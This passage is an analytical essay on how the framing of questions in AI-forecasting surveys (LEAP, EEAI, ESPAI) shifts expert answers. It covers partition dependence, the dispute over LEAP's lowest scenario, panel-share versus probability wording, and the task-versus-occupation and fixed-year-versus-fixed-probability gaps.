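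The same study also shows the inconsistency that Idson and colleagues had described. With the "class" wording, people gave the stock an average 18% chance of coming first and a 76% chance of not doing so, which adds up to only 94%. For the other questions, the two answers generally added up to about 100%.

The replication tested wording that only hints at a division, on members of the public, so it is weak evidence of how strongly an explicit list affects experts. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) provide more relevant evidence in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. They analysed two sets of expert probabilities and modelled each answer as a mixture of the expert's underlying belief, partition dependence and the expert's answers to earlier questions. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared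 on the same screen. Some bias persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and the team suggested using the model to correct the answers afterwards.

Letting people express their uncertainty with a lower and an upper probability, instead of a single number, doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies that allowed this, and people's answers still depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

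### What the pull could do to a scenario forecast

A simple version of this idea needs only one formula. Let n be the number of options, p the respondent's underlying belief in one of them, and w the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the respondent ignores everything else). The stated probability is

w/n + (1 − w)p

Suppose a respondent believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance, and w is 0.4. With three options, the respondent's answer is 0.4/3 + 0.6 × 0.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%. The same belief gives an answer of 26% with two options and 16% with four.

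The value of 0.4 is only an illustration, but Fox and Clemen's results can be used for a rough estimate of plausible values. In the Decision Analysis Society, a complete pull would have moved the answer by 60 points, from 20% (one range out of five) to 80% (four out of five). The actual difference was 15 points, so w was about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for the Jakarta index. The table shows what a respondent with a 10% belief in rapid progress would answer at each strength.

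| Strength of the pull (w) | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (decision analysts) | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.4 (illustration) | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| 0.5 (students on the NASDAQ) | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| 1 (students on the Jakarta index) | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Adding a fourth scenario to a set of three lowers the stated probability of each existing scenario by w/12 if the respondent's belief in it stays the same. At w = 0.4, the drop is about three percentage points, which is small for a scenario at 47% but large for one at 10%.

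Nobody has measured w for the AI scenarios, but we can use the answers to set an upper limit on it. Under the formula, the average probability given to any one of three options can't be lower than a third of the average w. The economists in EEAI gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, so their average w was at most 0.42. If we assume they all had the same w, we can also work backwards from their answers to their underlying beliefs.

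| Scenario | Stated average | Belief if w = 0.25 | Belief if w = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 40% | 42% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 52% | 58% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 8% | 0% |

The slow share barely changes because it was already close to a third. The rapid share could come mostly or even entirely from the three-way split. I would not put much weight on the last column, since some economists surely believed that rapid progress was possible. But correcting for even the weaker pull found among decision analysts would nearly halve the figure policymakers are most likely to care about.

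The formula treats every option as equally attractive before the respondent starts thinking, but a real respondent may begin from the middle scenario because it looks like the safe answer. The formula also leaves out what the respondent learns, or wrongly infers, from the scenario descriptions.

### The dispute over the lowest LEAP scenario

In November 2025, Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that LEAP's slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest of three options. Bouchard's concern was anchoring, in which a value in a question pulls people's estimates towards it. If the slow scenario has AI making coffee, writing respectable short stories and handling half of all one-day programming jobs in 2030, a respondent may come to see that as the natural minimum. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which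 AI more or less stagnates until 2031, or makes only modest progress.

Toby Crisford, another commenter, similarly proposed defining the lowest scenario as one in which AI's abilities do not improve significantly after 2025, even if many more people use them, and asking respondents separately what AI can already do. Crisford thought that the label "slow" and the scenario's place at the bottom of the range would influence how respondents saw present-day AI.

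These critics raise two separate issues. Whether the slow scenario was a realistic minimum depends on how AI develops, while whether the set of scenarios influenced the answers depends on the respondents. A minimum that is unrealistically high does no harm if everyone reads it as "this much or less", but even a realistic one can influence answers, as the ranges did for the decision analysts.

The slow scenario combined a software threshold that was within reach by mid-2026 with household robots that still required progress. We can't tell from the results how much of the slow share came from people who expected AI to stagnate. A policymaker would probably want to know, because an AI industry that has stopped improving is very different from one that has advanced enough to sell household robots.

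Connacher Murphy replied that the phrase "best matching" already covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The reply is logically correct, since a respondent who expects stagnation can put 100% on "slow" without contradiction.

But covering every possible value doesn't answer the worry about anchoring, as Bouchard pointed out. The ranges in Fox and Clemen's experiments did that too, and the answers still changed with the list of ranges. In the experiment about the size of a society's membership, for example, the range "400 or less" included zero. The respondents in that experiment were specialists in assessing probabilities, so expertise doesn't protect much against the effect.

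Murphy also said that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities, meaning anything outside the range of the three descriptions. Other LEAP questions do that, including one on the size of AI's effect on society, and Murphy described the survey as a "portfolio of questions". More scenarios would have made the survey longer, which has its own drawbacks. This is a reasonable defence of LEAP as a whole, because a reader who wants to know how likely the panel thinks stagnation is can look elsewhere in the survey. The defence is much weaker when someone quotes the scenario percentages on their own, as the institute's announcement did.

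Benjamin Tereick agreed that, in hindsight, the question might have included an option for progress that falls behind all three scenarios. This would have let respondents who expected stagnation say so, but it would also have influenced the probabilities people gave. Under the formula with w = 0.4, someone who thinks stagnation has a 2% chance would give it 11% as one of four options. By contrast, judging by the fault-tree results, people who think stagnation is likely would probably give it too little probability if it were a short line beneath three long descriptions. Describing stagnation in as much detail as the other scenarios would at least avoid that underestimate.

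### Can the answers rule out a distortion?

Tereick doubted that the existing set of scenarios had distorted the answers much, partly because several other LEAP questions let respondents predict very low capabilities or little effect on society. Tereick argued that if the scenario question had a huge framing effect, it would either affect those answers too, which seemed implausible, or produce a visible mismatch between them and the scenario answers.

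The pull towards equal shares acts on the options of one question, so it would not need to affect a separate question about, say, a test score, which has a different set of possible answers. It could instead make the scenario probabilities inconsistent with respondents' other forecasts, but this is hard to check. Bouchard tried briefly and found no other question that could be compared with the scenarios one to one, since none asks for the probability of the same bundle of abilities. Tereick accepted this. Someone would have noticed if respondents had predicted rapid progress in the scenario question and stagnation everywhere else, but a shift of five or ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

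Tereick's other reason was that experts gave the slow scenario 28% on average. If most of them had thought, like Bouchard, that it described something close to AGI, they should have given it most of their probability, because nearly every future they considered plausible would fall short of the other two scenarios. Tereick took the lower figure as a sign that most respondents didn't find the description wildly off as a minimum.

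Bouchard answered that no result could settle the matter. If the panel had given 95% to slow, 4% to moderate and 1% to rapid progress, a defender could have said that the respondents had seen through the framing. Bouchard argued that if both a low and a high share for "slow" can be taken as proof that the question worked, neither should be. To find a wording effect, researchers have to ask at least two versions of the question and compare the answers.

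One version of the question can't show the size of the effect, because it gives only one number for each scenario and the formula has two unknowns, the belief and the pull. An answer of 28% could come from a belief of 28% and no pull, or from a belief of 24% and a pull of 0.4. In LEAP, the public gave rapid progress 26% and the experts gave it 23%. The public's answer is slightly closer to a third, which could be because people who know less about AI are more affected by the list of options, or because the public expects faster progress.

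However, Bouchard goes too far in concluding that the results have no bearing on the question. The imagined result of 95/4/1 would be strong evidence against a pull towards equal shares, because an average of 1% for one of three options is impossible if w is above 0.03. The actual result is also informative, because a pull towards equal shares can lower an answer only as far as one third, and the experts' average for "slow" was below that. So the pull can't have hidden a panel that mostly expected little progress, and if anything it made the slow share slightly too large.

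Anchoring on the content of the scenarios is harder to rule out. Three paragraphs about increasingly capable AI might have changed respondents' actual beliefs by persuading them that the slow scenario was the least they should expect. Someone who had thought stagnation likely might then have moved from "slow" to "moderate", which could have lowered the average for "slow" to below a third. Fox and Clemen's experiments don't measure this effect, because they used numerical ranges without descriptions.

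Tereick's argument is therefore fairly good evidence about how respondents read the slow scenario, but much weaker evidence that the set of scenarios didn't affect their answers. Bouchard identifies a plausible source of error but gives no evidence of its size or direction in LEAP. Comparing the three scenarios with a version that adds a fourth, for stagnation, could provide some. The addition wouldn't change the meaning of "rapid", so if the probability given to "rapid" changed by more than chance would explain, the list of options would be the likely cause.

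## Asking for a probability or for a share of a future panel

Researchers can ask different questions about the same set of scenarios. The simplest is a direct probability question, which asks for the respondent's own probability that a scenario will happen. LEAP and EEAI instead asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts picking the best-matching scenario at the end of 2030, and to predict how the panel would vote. EEAI used a plurality question, which asks for the chance that a scenario gets more votes than any other. LEAP's first survey used a panel-share question, which asks what percentage of the votes each scenario gets.

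| Form | Key words | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability question | "What is the probability that, in 2030, progress will be rapid?" | neither survey (titotal's wording) |
| Plurality question | "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts" | EEAI |
| Panel-share question | "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" | LEAP, first survey |

Bouchard explained the difference with an election. If a forecaster predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the national vote, Biden's chance of winning could be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it certainly isn't 55%. The panel-share question corresponds to the vote share and the plurality question to the chance of winning, while the direct question doesn't involve votes.

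The answers can differ even when the respondent is certain how AI will progress. Suppose someone is certain of the uneven future described earlier (rapid progress in research, moderate in software, slow in household robots) and expects the panel to split 30/45/25 between slow, moderate and rapid. They would answer the panel-share question with 30/45/25, but the plurality question with 0/100/0, because they are sure "moderate" will win. If they think research matters most, they would answer the direct question with 0/0/100. A reader who mistook 30/45/25 for probabilities would think this person was very unsure about the future of AI.

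EEAI told respondents to consider both how capable AI might be in 2030 and how much experts might disagree about a given level of capability. This disagreement matters in a panel-share question even when the winning scenario is obvious, whereas in a plurality question it matters only if it could change the winner.

### One set of beliefs and several correct answers

titotal worked through an example with only two outcomes, rapid progress and everything else. A respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the respondent gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid". If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The answer to the plurality question should then be

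0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, although the respondent's own probability is only 23%. The panel's mistakes don't cancel out, because the respondent considers it much more likely that progress won't be rapid, which leaves more room for mistakes in that direction. Even if the panel is equally reliable in both cases, with a 10% chance of error, the answer is 28%.

Doubts about the panel can also lower the answer. With the 90% and 20% from the example, someone who gives rapid progress an 80% chance should answer 76%. The answer equals the respondent's own probability when that probability is about 67%, and is higher than it below that point and lower above it. The plurality question will therefore tend to produce higher numbers than the direct question for a scenario that most people consider unlikely, as long as respondents think the panel might get it wrong.

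For the panel-share question, we can read the 90% and 20% as vote shares. The respondent expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. No single number describes both outcomes, so the best answer depends on how the researchers will score it.

If the penalty is the squared error, the respondent should choose the x that minimises

0.23 × (0.90 − x)² + 0.77 × (0.20 − x)²

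The minimum is at the weighted average of the two shares, which is again 36%. If the penalty is the absolute error (the distance between the answer and the result), the best answer is 20%. Raising the answer from 20% to 21% has a 77% chance of moving it one point further from the result and only a 23% chance of moving it one point closer.

titotal's post gives 35% for the squared error, or 20 people out of a panel of 57. The exact average is 20.6 people, or 36%. The post also has 49 or 13 people choosing "rapid", which would give an average of 37%, but 90% and 20% of 57 are about 51 and 11.

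According to titotal, LEAP uses the squared error, so a respondent who follows the instructions perfectly should say 36%. Someone who reports the most likely vote will say 20%, and someone who forgets about the panel will say 23%. Titotal points out that we can't expect people to work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, and the end of the question doesn't repeat what respondents have to estimate.

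Bouchard uses the example of a volcano to show how confusing this can be. Suppose researchers want the probability that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland will erupt by 2050, but ask what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it has a 49% chance should answer 0%, so neither answer would reveal the probability.

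This is correct for absolute error, but under squared error the best answers are 51% and 49%, the probabilities the researchers wanted. The method works here because volcanologists will all agree on whether the volcano has erupted. It works less well for AI scenarios, because experts who agree about what AI can do may still choose different scenarios.

EEAI also used a panel for narrower questions, which are closer to the volcano example. In one, respondents gave the probability that the median member of an expert panel will agree at the end of 2030 that people can buy a household robot that does at least four of five named chores as well as the median human and in more than 99% of attempts. Experts may disagree about what counts as a basic meal, but probably far less than about whether progress has been "moderate". The answers should therefore be close to the respondents' own probabilities.

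### Why researchers ask about a panel

The main reason to ask about a future panel's vote is that the vote gives the question a definite result, so researchers can score the answers even if experts in 2030 disagree about which scenario happened. Connacher Murphy admitted that some people find this approach unintuitive, but said that it lets LEAP reward accuracy on the scenario question. Murphy added that others might consider such rewards less important.

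Murphy called the method intersubjective resolution, meaning that a group's judgement decides the outcome. As precedents, Murphy cited Witkowski and colleagues (2017) and Karger and colleagues (2021), and said both rely on the wisdom of crowds. This is the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be more accurate than that of most of its members. If the group is usually right, researchers can use its judgement in place of the truth.

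Such a reward works as long as respondents expect the panel to notice what has happened. In titotal's example, a respondent whose probability of rapid progress rises by 10 percentage points should raise their answer by 7 points, because they expect the panel's vote for "rapid" to be 70 points higher if progress is rapid than if it isn't. A respondent who thinks the panel will vote the same way whatever happens has no reason to change their answer.

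Having the panel vote in 2030 rather than today also helps. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an impressive model that the public doesn't know about. If the researchers compared the employee's forecast with what other experts currently believe, the employee would do best to ignore the model, since the others haven't seen it. By 2030 the panel will know about the model too, so the employee has a reason to take it into account.

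titotal quotes another argument from Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys. In his example, a stubborn expert called Bob will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario no matter what happens. A direct question would only reveal Bob's fixed opinion. But Bob may still have a good idea of what other experts will say, and researchers can reward him for predicting it correctly.

A commenter on titotal's post mentioned another advantage of asking what others think, which is that people sometimes hide opinions they find embarrassing and may answer this kind of question more honestly. This seems less relevant to a survey about AI progress than to one about, say, tax evasion, but an economist who privately expects rapid progress might worry about looking naive.

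These benefits depend on the panel voting. LEAP's surveys are only certain to continue until mid-2028, so the organisers may have to bring the panel back together for a vote at the end of 2030. Respondents also have to guess who will still be on it. EEAI's panel is imaginary, so someone would first have to recruit it. Rewarding respondents for predicting the vote correctly would justify asking them the more complicated question, but EEAI gave its prizes for good explanations, not for accuracy.

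If a vote is held, the scores of panel-share answers are less sensitive to close results. Suppose 100 panel members split 40/41/19 between slow, moderate and rapid, and a forecaster had answered 30/60/10. On the plurality question, "moderate" counts as the outcome and the squared-error score is 0.26 (lower is better). If one member switches from moderate to slow, "slow" wins and the score jumps to 0.86. On the panel-share question, the same switch only raises the score from 0.054 to 0.060. LEAP's panel-share question therefore produces steadier scores than EEAI's plurality question, although its answers are harder to interpret as probabilities.

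### What a single number can't separate

titotal accepted that Karger's argument was reasonable, but doubted that one question could separate Bob's view from everyone else's. Suppose two people both say there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". One thinks that AI progress is equally likely to be rapid or not, and that the panel will judge it correctly. The other thinks that the panel members are "monkeys who answer randomly". They have completely different beliefs but give the same answer. titotal therefore wanted LEAP to ask for the respondent's own probability as well.

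The average LEAP expert answered 23% for rapid progress. If all the experts had the same expectations about the panel and answered the question exactly as asked, we could calculate their average belief in rapid progress from this answer. It would be (0.23 − b) / (a − b), where a is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b is the share they expect to choose it if progress isn't rapid.

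| Panel's vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel's vote for "rapid" if it isn't | Average belief in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The third row uses the numbers from titotal's example, which probably overstate the problem. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the median expert answered 20%, and a quarter of the experts answered 10% or less. Someone who expects at least 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" in every possible future can't consistently answer 10%. So either many experts expected fewer mistaken votes than titotal's respondent, or they weren't thinking about votes at all.

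The plurality question has the same problem, and we can't convert answers from one form to the other either. A scenario needs more than a third of the votes to beat two others. If someone expects "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average, the chance that it wins can be anything from zero to almost 69%. It is zero if the respondent is sure that the share will be 23%, and close to 69% if they expect "rapid" to get either just over a third of the votes and win, or no votes at all. Few people would have such strange expectations, but even ordinary ones could produce quite different chances of winning.

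### How a share of the panel became a probability

Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, but reported the answers as probabilities. When they released the first LEAP results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one, which left about 49% for moderate progress.

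They also described the question inconsistently. In their summary, they wrote that respondents had forecast whether "the average LEAP panelist" would say that progress was slow, moderate or rapid. In footnotes, they described the question as being about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The actual wording, given in the appendix, asked for a percentage of panelists.

Bouchard published the criticism on 14 November, four days after the release. It first focused on the lowest scenario and the missing words "best matching", but Bouchard added the same day that the question was about shares. Connacher Murphy initially defended the use of probabilities. On 17 November, Murphy said the team was relying on intersubjective resolution and promised to make this clearer in the paper. Murphy still thought the results could be expressed as the probability that reality best matches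 a scenario.

As the table above shows, this defence requires the future panel to be unanimous and correct, or its mistakes to happen to cancel out, so that the expected share equals the probability. A unanimous panel seems unlikely, given that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI.

On 20 November, Bouchard raised the problem as a separate objection. A respondent would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow". Bouchard had trouble convincing the team and credits titotal with persuading them. By 2 December the institute had changed both the paper and its online announcement. The paper now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario, and the announcement describes the 28% for slow progress in the same way.

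The old version continued to spread. In a December blog post summarising the LEAP results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" that the world would closely mirror the rapid scenario. This isn't surprising, because "a 23% chance" is much easier to remember and repeat than a forecast of how a panel will vote.

The correction makes the paper consistent with the question, but respondents may have answered a different question. titotal reports that David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in LEAP, admitted misreading it. titotal thought that many others had probably done the same, since even the report had mixed up the three forms. Members of the public, who had less experience with such questions, were presumably even more likely to misread it.

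The explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote also suggest many experts were thinking about AI rather than votes. One wrote that the 2.5 years since the release of ChatGPT did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". This isn't proof, because predicting a vote also requires thinking about AI. But if most respondents did ignore the panel, the original phrase "a 23% chance" was closer to what they meant than the corrected version.

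Karger told titotal that the error didn't affect the results much, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but considered the question important because only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

The finding that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies depends on the 23% more than any other finding does. Murphy and colleagues compared the figure with predictions such as Elon Musk's, from December 2024, that AI would almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. The error doesn't change the result of this comparison, because every belief in the table above is far below certainty. However, the difference between 4% and 28% would matter a lot to a policymaker deciding how much to spend on preparing for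 rapid progress.

Similar simplifications appear in descriptions of EEAI. Karger and colleagues explain in their results that respondents had to predict a panel's judgement, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the answers as each respondent's probability "that the world will end up in" a scenario. In their summary for the institute, they write that economists "assign a 14% chance" to rapid progress. This wording is less misleading than the original LEAP report, because the plurality question does ask for a probability, although strictly speaking it's the probability of a result in a vote.

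### Why LEAP and EEAI gave different answers

LEAP's panel answered questions about the scenarios again in the shortened EEAI survey, between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues compared the results with their own. The table gives each group's median, with the range of the middle half of answers in parentheses. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, who don't have their own row because EEAI had no such group.

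| Group | Slow, EEAI | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, EEAI | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% (17–60) | 25% (15–40) | 10% (7–20) | 20% (10–30) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 30% (17–60) | 20% (10–30) | 15% (5–20) | 23% (12–30) |
| All experts | 30% (18–60) | 24% (12–31) | 10% (5–20) | 20% (10–30) |
| Superforecasters | 41% (30–66) | 26% (15–34) | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) |
| General public | 30% (20–60) | 28% (20–35) | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) |

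The median economist gave rapid progress 20% in LEAP, twice as much as in EEAI. The medians for moderate progress were similar in both surveys, at around 50%, so the main difference is that economists gave less probability to slow progress and more to rapid progress in LEAP. In every group, answers for the slow scenario varied much less in LEAP. For example, the top quarter of the public's answers started at 60% in EEAI and at 35% in LEAP.

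Asking about shares of a panel should bring answers closer together, because people who expect a panel to disagree will rarely predict that 60% or more of it will choose the same scenario. But in February LEAP's panel answered an abridged version of EEAI's own survey, and that version very probably included the plurality question along with the scenarios. If so, both surveys asked for the same quantity, and the form of the question can't directly explain the difference.

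Karger and colleagues also suggest that the results differed because the surveys had different participants and took place at different times. Economists made up 57% of the experts in EEAI but only 23% in LEAP, which could explain part of the difference in the "all experts" row, but not the difference between the two surveys' economists. However, LEAP had recruited economists who study AI, whereas only 24 of the 69 economists in EEAI came from that group, and most of the others worked on growth and technology in general. Economists who study AI may well expect faster progress.

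The choice of participants less easily explains the answers of the superforecasters, whose median for slow progress was 41% in EEAI and 26% in LEAP. The institute already knew many of them from earlier projects, and they had to meet the same standard of accuracy in both surveys. The choice of participants could explain the whole pattern only if it pushed answers in a similar direction in several groups that the researchers recruited separately.

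Timing could affect the answers of all groups. EEAI had started four months before LEAP's February survey, so most of its respondents probably answered earlier and may have known less about recent advances in AI. But LEAP's earlier results are evidence against a large effect. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the median expert answered 20% for the rapid scenario, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. The February figures for all experts are the same. Either the news between the two surveys hardly changed the panel's expectations, or the change of question happened to hide the effect of that news.

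The identical figures also fit Mathers's admission. If most panelists had carefully predicted shares in 2025 and then carefully estimated the chance of winning in 2026, we would expect their answers to change. They may instead have given their own probability of rapid progress both times. They may also have repeated answers they remembered from 2025. Some of the less interested experts had also left the panel by 2026.

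EEAI's question also included preliminary results from LEAP's first survey, in which the average expert expected 29.8% of the panel to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. If these figures influenced anyone, they probably moved EEAI's answers closer to LEAP's, so the two surveys might have differed even more without them.

The panel-share question could still have had an indirect effect. Many of LEAP's panelists had answered it in 2025, and some may have kept thinking in terms of a divided vote when they saw the same scenarios again. That would help explain why so few of them gave the slow scenario a very high probability. But this is only a guess, and the differences between the economists in the two surveys are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

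## How wording and number formats have moved answers in other AI surveys

ESPAI is better suited than LEAP and EEAI to showing the effect of wording, because its organisers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Gaps between the answers to different versions that are too large to be chance must therefore come from the questions, and some of these gaps are several decades wide.

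### Every task or every occupation

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. They asked 774 others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

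The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Earlier rounds had similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported waits of 45 and 122 years in the 2016 round.

| Round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
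| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is also in the wrong direction, with the occupation date later than the task date. An occupation such as surgery is either one complicated task or a collection of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date, and it could be earlier because some tasks, such as tying a child's shoelaces, are not anyone's whole occupation.

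The dates in the table come from curves that the researchers fitted to the answers, but the gap is just as clear in the answers themselves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the medians for 2023:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
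| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Respondents asked about machines doing every task typically put the chance at 50% within 20 years, while those asked about machines doing every occupation typically put it at only 10% within 40 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. Bouchard, in a comment under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, attributed it to "essentially just" changing one word. Murphy replied that people can reasonably dispute whether doing all tasks is the same as doing all occupations. The versions also differed in two other ways, either of which might have contributed to the gap.

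One difference is that only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If respondents to the occupation version expected a war or some other catastrophe to hold back research, they should have given lower probabilities.

On average, respondents gave a 34.7% chance that machines would do every task within 20 years and a 12.3% chance for every occupation. If the instruction alone explained the difference, the average respondent would have to put the chance of avoiding a major disruption to science within 20 years at no more than 12.3/34.7, or about 35%, which means at least a 65% chance of disruption. A few respondents may have been that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the whole group was.

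The two versions also differed in the questions that came before. Respondents to the occupation version first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. If so, the later date could be the more carefully considered one, since respondents to the task version did not have to name the hardest task.

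However, a similar gap appears for single jobs. In the 2016 data, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in North America expected machines to do every task in 74 years, but expected the single job of AI researcher to take 124 years. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Respondents gave much later dates even for one job, so naming the hardest job can't be the whole explanation. The Asian group's answers were also inconsistent within the occupation questions, because they expected all jobs to be automated in 104 years, five years before the job of AI researcher.

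### What people picture when they read "task"

Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Robots would then be the bottleneck. The occupations that people named as the last to go don't fit this well. The largest group, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Surgeons and dancers need skilled hands, but most mathematicians can manage with a pencil. (Some AI researchers may simply have named their own job.)

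The team also suspects, from trials with test respondents, that some people thought about adoption in the occupation version despite instructions not to. This seems plausible because "full automation of labor", the survey's name for that event, sounds like a world in which nobody works any more, whereas "high-level machine intelligence", its name for the other event, sounds like something in a laboratory.

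Another possibility is that people read "every task" as "nearly every task". This would make a real difference. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, AI can do 90% of all tasks, and the missing tasks are spread evenly. The chance that AI can do all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%, so most jobs would still need a person. If AI can do 99% of tasks, the figure rises to 82%. Someone who expects AI to do nearly everything by 2047 could quite reasonably expect whole occupations to hold out for much longer.

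*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked 289 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. To define these tasks, the survey referred respondents to O\*NET, a database of the tasks in current American occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. The same method gave 2058 when applied to answers from a 2016 survey that asked about *every* task. Asking about every task instead of more than 90% of them seems to have made no difference, although the two groups answered three years apart.

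In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran another survey, in which they defined scenarios by the share of human tasks that AI could automate. Rose Hadshar's comparison of AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists 2068 as that survey's 50% date, compared with 2060 for the 2019 survey and 2061 for the 2016 survey. These dates lie within eight years of one another even though the definitions differ considerably in what they require, whereas replacing tasks with occupations shifted the dates by 69 years or more.

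The 2019 question also left out the instruction about disruption, and respondents still gave almost the same date as in 2016. This is further evidence that the instruction matters little, although the easier threshold could have hidden its effect.

The most likely explanation is that people think of a task as something narrow with a clear end, and of an occupation as including such tasks along with responsibility, difficult clients and unexpected problems. The definitions don't contain this difference, so it is a wording effect. It is still meaningful, because respondents were probably giving honest answers about two different futures.

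### The probability by a year, or the year for a probability

Researchers can ask about the timing of an event in two ways. In a fixed-year question, they give a year and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is this within 20 years?" In a fixed-probability question, they give a probability and ask for the year, as in "In how many years will this have a 50% chance of having happened?" Someone who answers "50%" to the first should answer "20 years" to the second. Grace and colleagues called the two forms "logically equivalent" in their 2017 paper, except that they ask about different points of the same forecast.

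Respondents answer differently when asked for the probability of an event by a given year (the fixed-year form) than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability (the fixed-probability form). The 2023 round of ESPAI randomly assigned each person to one form for the whole survey. The combined forecast for every task reached 50% after 34 years with the fixed-year form and after 17 years with the fixed-probability form. In Adamczewski's example, about retail salespeople, the median respondent to the fixed-year form gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, while about 85% of respondents to the fixed-probability form put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

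The 2016 and 2019 surveys had the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probability form gave timelines "57% shorter" in 2019, but their own figures imply a smaller effect. They used a regression on the logarithm of the number of years and found a coefficient of −0.570 for this form. To turn that back into years, we take

e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

which means that the timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The same calculation for the 2016 survey, where the coefficient was −0.34, gives timelines about 29% shorter.

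| Survey | Fixed-probability timelines compared with fixed-year ones |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 29% shorter |
| 2019 | about 43% shorter |
| 2023 | 50% shorter (17 years against 34) |

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their 2019 result to add that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. The result would be weak on its own, because with many possible predictors in the regressions, one or two may look important by chance. But the effect has the same direction in all three surveys, the last of which was much larger, so it is hard to attribute to chance.

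Nobody has established why this happens, but respondents may take the numbers printed on the form as a hint about what a normal answer looks like. Someone who sees "10 years", "20 years" and "40 years" gets a hint that the event could be decades away, while someone who has to fill in the number of years has no such hint and may think of a shorter period. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts either. ESPAI's organisers give them equal weight, so the date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, falls between the 17 years from one half of the respondents and the 34 from the other.

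The effect matters less for comparisons over time. In 2022 the combined forecast for AI doing every task was 37 years. In 2023 even the slower of the two forms gave 34 years, so forecasts had shortened whichever form one prefers. Surveys that keep their wording constant can give reasonable evidence that opinion has shifted, even when the dates depend on the wording.

### How three answers become a curve

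Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for an event. To combine the two forms, the researchers need each person's probability for every year, including years that the survey didn't mention. They get it by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. The probability that the event happens within t years is

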